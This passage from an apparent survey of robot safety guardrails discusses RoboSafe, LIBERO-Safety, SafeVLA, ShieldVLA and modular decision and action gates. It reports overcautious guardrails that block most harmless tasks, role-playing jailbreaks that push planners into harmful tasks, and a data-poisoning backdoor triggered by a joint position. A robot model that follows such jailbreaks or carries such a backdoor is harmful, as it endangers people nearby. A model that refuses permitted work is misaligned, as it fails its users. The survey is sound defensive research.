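*Human approval* adds a reviewer whose blind spots probably differ from the model's. In *EMBGuard* (2026), people scored 85.6 at recognising whether a situation was risky, and GPT-5.1 scored 55.5. At naming the specific hazard, people scored 63.6 and GPT-5.1 scored 31.9, so people also miss many hazards. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

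Approval also depends on what the person is asked to read. *STL* (2023) found that people do not reliably understand what rules written in temporal logic permit, and that experts overestimate how readable such rules are. A forbidden column drawn over a photograph of the table would probably be easier to judge than a formula, but with either one, the person would notice a missing rule only if they thought of the hazard themselves. If hundreds of robots needed approval for each new scene, they could end up in a queue like Waymo's cars.

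*Default limits* apply even if neither model identifies a hazard. Brunke and colleagues keep the limits on collisions and joint movement active whatever GPT-4o writes. Chen and Chandra cap α according to the robot's speed and surroundings, so a mistaken rating cannot make the robot move less cautiously than the cap allows. Neither default would protect a laptop from water, because the semantic filter lets the arm pass over anything that GPT-4o has not listed as off limits.

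A stricter default would forbid carrying liquids over any object until the model had cleared that object as safe. If the model overlooked a laptop, the arm would then go around it instead of carrying the cup over it. The model could still clear an object by mistake, and on a crowded table the arm might have to wait for the model to clear many objects before it could move the cup.

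## How RoboSafe looks for harmful tasks made of permitted movements

Limits written before a robot moves cover only the hazards their author thought of. A task can also do harm without coming near any limit on movement. A motion filter does not take the purpose of a command into account, so its guarantee holds whatever the planner's goal is, but it will not block a command because the goal is harmful.

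### Two harmful tasks within every limit

Suppose a kitchen robot has limits on speed, grip force and distance from people. Its planner tells it to add oil to a soup, but it picks up the drain cleaner next to the oil.

| Movement | With the oil | With the drain cleaner | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the bottle | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Grip it | 8 N | 8 N | 20 N |
| Carry it past the cook | 60 cm away | 60 cm away | At least 30 cm |
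| Tilt it over the pot | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

A filter that uses only these numbers must treat both bottles the same, so it either allows the poisoning or forbids adding oil. Stricter limits would not change that.

In another case, the robot turns on a stove and drives to another room. Turning on a stove is a normal part of cooking, and leaving a kitchen is harmless. The harm comes from failing to turn the stove off, so there may be no single command to refuse. A shield could enforce a rule such as "turn the stove off within ten minutes", but someone has to write such a rule for every appliance.

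### How RoboSafe turns a hazard into a check

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail for both kinds of harm. The guardrail checks each step of a plan, such as "turn on the microwave", before the robot carries it out. A separate vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the user's instruction, the current camera image and the proposed step.

The guardrail has two memories. The long-term memory stores earlier situations, each with a short test written in code and an explanation of why an action was dangerous or harmless. It starts with eight examples and grows as the robot works. The short-term memory holds the steps the robot has taken under the current instruction.

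What RoboSafe calls forward reasoning judges the next step in its present surroundings:

1. The model lists the visible objects and the properties that matter for safety, such as whether something is sharp or switched on.
2. Software retrieves the three most relevant cases from the long-term memory. Similarity of the action counts for 60% of the score and similarity of the situation for 40%. A further weight keeps harmless cases, which are more common, from crowding out dangerous ones.
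3. Guided by those cases, the model explains the risk in words and then writes tests in Python.
4. A Python interpreter runs the tests, and RoboSafe blocks the step if any of them detects a danger.

For a microwave, a test might amount to this:

block if action = "turn on microwave" and a metal object is inside

With only food inside, the same step goes ahead.

Backward reasoning deals with the order of events. At the start of a task, the model derives rules of three types from the instruction:

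| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | One step must come before another | Take the fork out before turning on the microwave |
| Obligation | A step must follow within a set number of steps | Turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on |
| Adjacency | A step must follow immediately | Put the knife down straight after cutting |

One test instruction was to turn on a stove and then slice an apple. In such a case, RoboSafe inserts the missing step of turning the stove off, then lets the planner resume.

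These rules count steps rather than minutes, and two steps might take four seconds or a quarter of an hour. Boiling an egg requires leaving the stove on for a while. The short-term memory also covers only one instruction. If a person tells the robot to turn on the stove in one instruction and to go elsewhere in the next, the record of the stove may be gone. Forward reasoning could then catch the problem only if the stove was still in view.

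RoboSafe stores a new test in its long-term memory if the test's code ran without an error. That code can still encode a wrong rule, which would then guide later judgements.

### What it blocked and what it cost

The tests used three planning programs built on GPT-4o (ReAct, ProgPrompt and Reflexion) in simulated homes. The table averages the results over all three.

| Guardrail | Harmful tasks carried out | Long tasks completed safely | Harmless tasks completed |
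|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 8.0% | 96.2% |
| Poex: safety rules in the planner's prompt | 74.9% | 6.7% | 39.1% |
| AgentSpec: hand-written rules | 66.2% | 6.0% | 91.2% |
| GuardAgent: built for software agents | 54.2% | 6.0% | 53.9% |
| ThinkSafe: a model judges each action | 7.6% | 4.0% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 32.0% | 89.0% |

RoboSafe reduced risky actions by 36.8% compared with leading alternatives, but its advantage depends heavily on the alternative. ThinkSafe blocked almost as many harmful tasks as RoboSafe, but it also stopped about three-quarters of the harmless ones, which would make a household robot nearly useless.

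RoboSafe itself lowers the success rate on harmless tasks by about seven percentage points. Most requests to a robot are harmless, so these failures could far outnumber the harmful tasks it prevents. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, RoboSafe would prevent about 0.8 harmful tasks per 1,000 requests and cause about 72 harmless ones to fail. An owner might accept that to prevent a fire, but probably not to prevent a broken mug.

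On long tasks with rules about order, RoboSafe quadrupled the share completed safely, but more than two-thirds still failed. When attackers used role-playing prompts meant to make the planners less cautious, the planners carried out 86.9% of harmful tasks without a guardrail and 5.2% with RoboSafe. The eight starting examples and the test tasks came from separate parts of the same benchmark, so results could be worse in an unfamiliar home.

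The physical trial used a small six-jointed arm with GPT-4o as planner. The two harmful tasks were swinging a knife around and dropping a wooden block on a figure lying below. RoboSafe stopped the arm both times, but two demonstrations are too few to estimate a success rate. The arm was still holding the knife or block when it stopped, so it would still need a suitable fallback.

### Why the check does not fit in a motor loop

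*RoboSafe* reports 0.15 seconds per step with the guardrail and 0.13 without it, counting verification and execution together. The 0.02-second difference is too short for a model in a data centre to process an image and write code, so the figure probably covers running the finished tests but not writing them. RoboGuard, which also has a large model write its rules, took several seconds per task.

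Even 0.15 seconds is long for a motor loop. A robot running at 50 Hz issues seven or eight commands in that time, and a balance controller at 1,000 Hz issues 150.

RoboSafe's tests refer to named actions and objects, so a faster model would not be enough to apply them to individual movements. A command to move the gripper 4 mm to the left doesn't include those names, and it can be the same whether the robot is pouring oil or drain cleaner. The check therefore belongs between the planner and the motion policy, where it can run once per subtask while the arm waits. A fast filter still has to supervise the movements themselves, because if someone walks up halfway through a step that was harmless when it began, RoboSafe does not check again until the next step.

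This arrangement also requires a planner that lists its steps. If a VLA model receives "make soup" and turns it straight into joint movements, RoboSafe has no steps to check.

### Physical and semantic safety in LIBERO-Safety

*LIBERO-Safety*, a simulated benchmark from June 2026, measures safe movement and the refusal of harmful requests separately. Its physical part has 60 tasks in four groups, and its semantic part has 15 tasks. Each group has three levels of difficulty.

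The physical tests covered eight VLA models trained on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without breaking any limit on contact or force. The table gives averages over the three levels for the best, second-best and weakest models.

| Physical tests | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping objects by a safe part | 58% | 45% | 6% |
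| Working with a person | 86% | 78% | 9% |
| Avoiding obstacles on a table | 59% | 52% | 10% |
| Avoiding hands that hold objects | 55% | 52% | 7% |

In the easiest table tests, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of runs and collided in only 2.7%, so most of its failures were not collisions. VLA models often hesitated until time ran out, moved the arm into a position it could not leave, or took hold of the wrong object. Taking the wrong bottle is harmless if both contain oil, but in the soup example it would be enough to cause the accident without a collision.

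The semantic part of the benchmark gives a model an image and an instruction, and the model must decide whether to refuse. *LIBERO-Safety* tested two models built for reasoning about robot tasks on this part, so it has no semantic scores for the VLA models.

| Harmful requests refused | RoboBrain2.0-7B | RynnBrain-CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80% | 56% |
| Dangerous for physical reasons | 40% | 72% |
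| Dangerous because of a subtle detail in the scene | 20% | 36% |

Even the model that handled subtle dangers better accepted nearly two-thirds of them. Both models are small, and larger ones would probably do better. Refusal rates alone can also make a model look better than it is, since one that refused everything would score 100%.

*LIBERO-Safety* also describes a motion filter based on a control barrier function. It corrects a whole action chunk at once and penalizes abrupt changes, because correcting every command separately can make the arm jerk. In one physical demonstration, the VLA model π0 had to put a bowl on a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it with the filter. Without a measured collision rate, we can't tell from this single case how much the filter helps in general. The filter acts only at the start of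 each chunk, so it cannot react to a hand that enters partway through.

### Training safety into the policy

Some researchers would rather have a policy that seldom proposes anything dangerous. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a mobile robot's policy in a large collection of simulated homes. They added traps such as tight corners, fragile objects packed together, a knife balanced on a table edge and active stovetops. Each violation adds to a cost, and the training looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the average cost within a limit:

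maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ b

E is the average over many runs, and b is the limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 20% of the cost of a comparable policy without safety training. A penalty weight enforces the limit during training, rising while the average cost is above b and falling while it is below.

| Task | Cost per run without safety training | Cost with it | Success without | Success with |
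|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find an object and pick it up | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

Across the three tasks, the total cost fell by 83.58%, and success rose slightly. All the work happens in training, so the finished policy needs no extra time for a check.

The drawback is that b limits only the average, so with a limit of 2, a policy could complete 99 runs without a violation and commit 200 in the hundredth. Zhang and colleagues report that the worst runs also improved, with the most severe about 1/35 as bad as before. When they gave the robot tasks it could not complete, it averaged 2.2 violations, compared with 71.7 for the policy without safety training. This is good evidence that the robot stays cautious even when it is failing at its task.

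But the hardest task still averaged about eight violations per run, and changing the colours in the scene raised that to about 15. The policy also learns mainly from the hazards it meets in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple rooms without the traps, average violations on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0. They transferred a policy to a physical two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles as the policy had in simulation, but they give no failure rate.

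Tayal and Nambi, in *ShieldVLA* (September 2026), also object to limits on averages. They train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe, as in reachability analysis. The policy learns only from the task reward where the network rates the robot as safe, and elsewhere learns only how to get back to safety. A vision-language model scores images for danger during training, but the finished policy runs alone, without a shield, despite the method's name.

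In five simulated settings, the share of runs that reached the goal without any violation was on average 13 percentage points higher than with SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi report that safety cost fell by an average of 57%, but averaging their results for the separate settings gives 47% or 55%, depending on the method. Violations remain common. The success rate was 68% in the best setting and 45% for a robot arm that had to reach past an obstacle.

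Training a policy to avoid accidents is also difficult, because it has to encounter danger to learn about it. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to predict the results of an action, including the risk of a collision, so the policy can learn from predicted accidents.

### The case for separate guardrails

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that neither a well-trained policy nor a single filter is enough to keep a robot safe. They distinguish action safety (respecting physical limits), decision safety (doing something appropriate in the situation) and human-centred safety (behaving in ways people expect and can trust). They propose a "decision gate" that reviews plans and an "action gate" that constrains motor commands. RoboSafe could serve as the decision gate and a control barrier function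 as the action gate.

Their main objection to trained-in safety is that no separate check can stop the policy's mistakes before they reach the motors. Catastrophes are also rare in training data, so the policy has the fewest examples of the failures that matter most. Engineers can test and update a separate check without retraining the robot. Hu and colleagues, who built AEGIS, also object that SafeVLA's behaviour still depends on a model's probabilistic outputs.

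Tampering is another reason to have limits on speed or distance that are independent of the robot's policy. Li and colleagues describe an attack that poisons training data so that a policy misbehaves when the robot's joints start in a particular position and works normally otherwise. Ordinary safety tests could miss the trigger, but an independent limit would still apply.

Supporters of training can reply that filters often obstruct the task. In one of Tayal and Nambi's navigation tests, a camera-based barrier filter had a lower safety cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 against 1.44), but only 24% of its runs succeeded, compared with 68% of ShieldVLA's. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA each improved both safety and success.

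Kim and colleagues think better coordination between the gates would reduce this loss. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. The gate could instead increase the action gate's minimum distance from 30 cm to 1 metre. The robot would then slow down and put the pan somewhere farther away, and the decision gate would intervene only if the action gate could not maintain that distance. The proposal is sensible, but the paper contains no experiment that tests it. Kim and colleagues also concede that a large model may delay the decision gate, and that models with similar training data may make the same mistakes. They suggest that the action gate could apply stricter limits while the decision gate is still computing.

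*LIBERO-Safety* reports that π0.5 collided in 60.3% of runs after training on demonstrations without obstacles. After training on 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, it collided in 12.7% of runs in a test with unfamiliar hand-held objects, and with 500 it collided in 10.0%. Safe examples seem to help a great deal, but using ten times as many removed only about a fifth of the remaining collisions.

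An engineer can use both approaches, and Kim and colleagues describe guardrails as a complement to retraining. If a filter missed one dangerous command in 100, and each unit of cost in SafeVLA's hardest task counted as one such command, a dangerous command would get through about once every 12 runs with safety training, compared with about once every two runs without it. The evidence so far does not support dropping the filter, because the trained policies still broke limits in every setting above.

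Training has not solved the drain cleaner problem either. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA measured hazards that a robot meets during harmless tasks, not whether it refuses a harmful one. SafeVLA comes closest with its rule against touching dangerous equipment such as an active stovetop, but that rule would also prevent the robot from turning the stove off.
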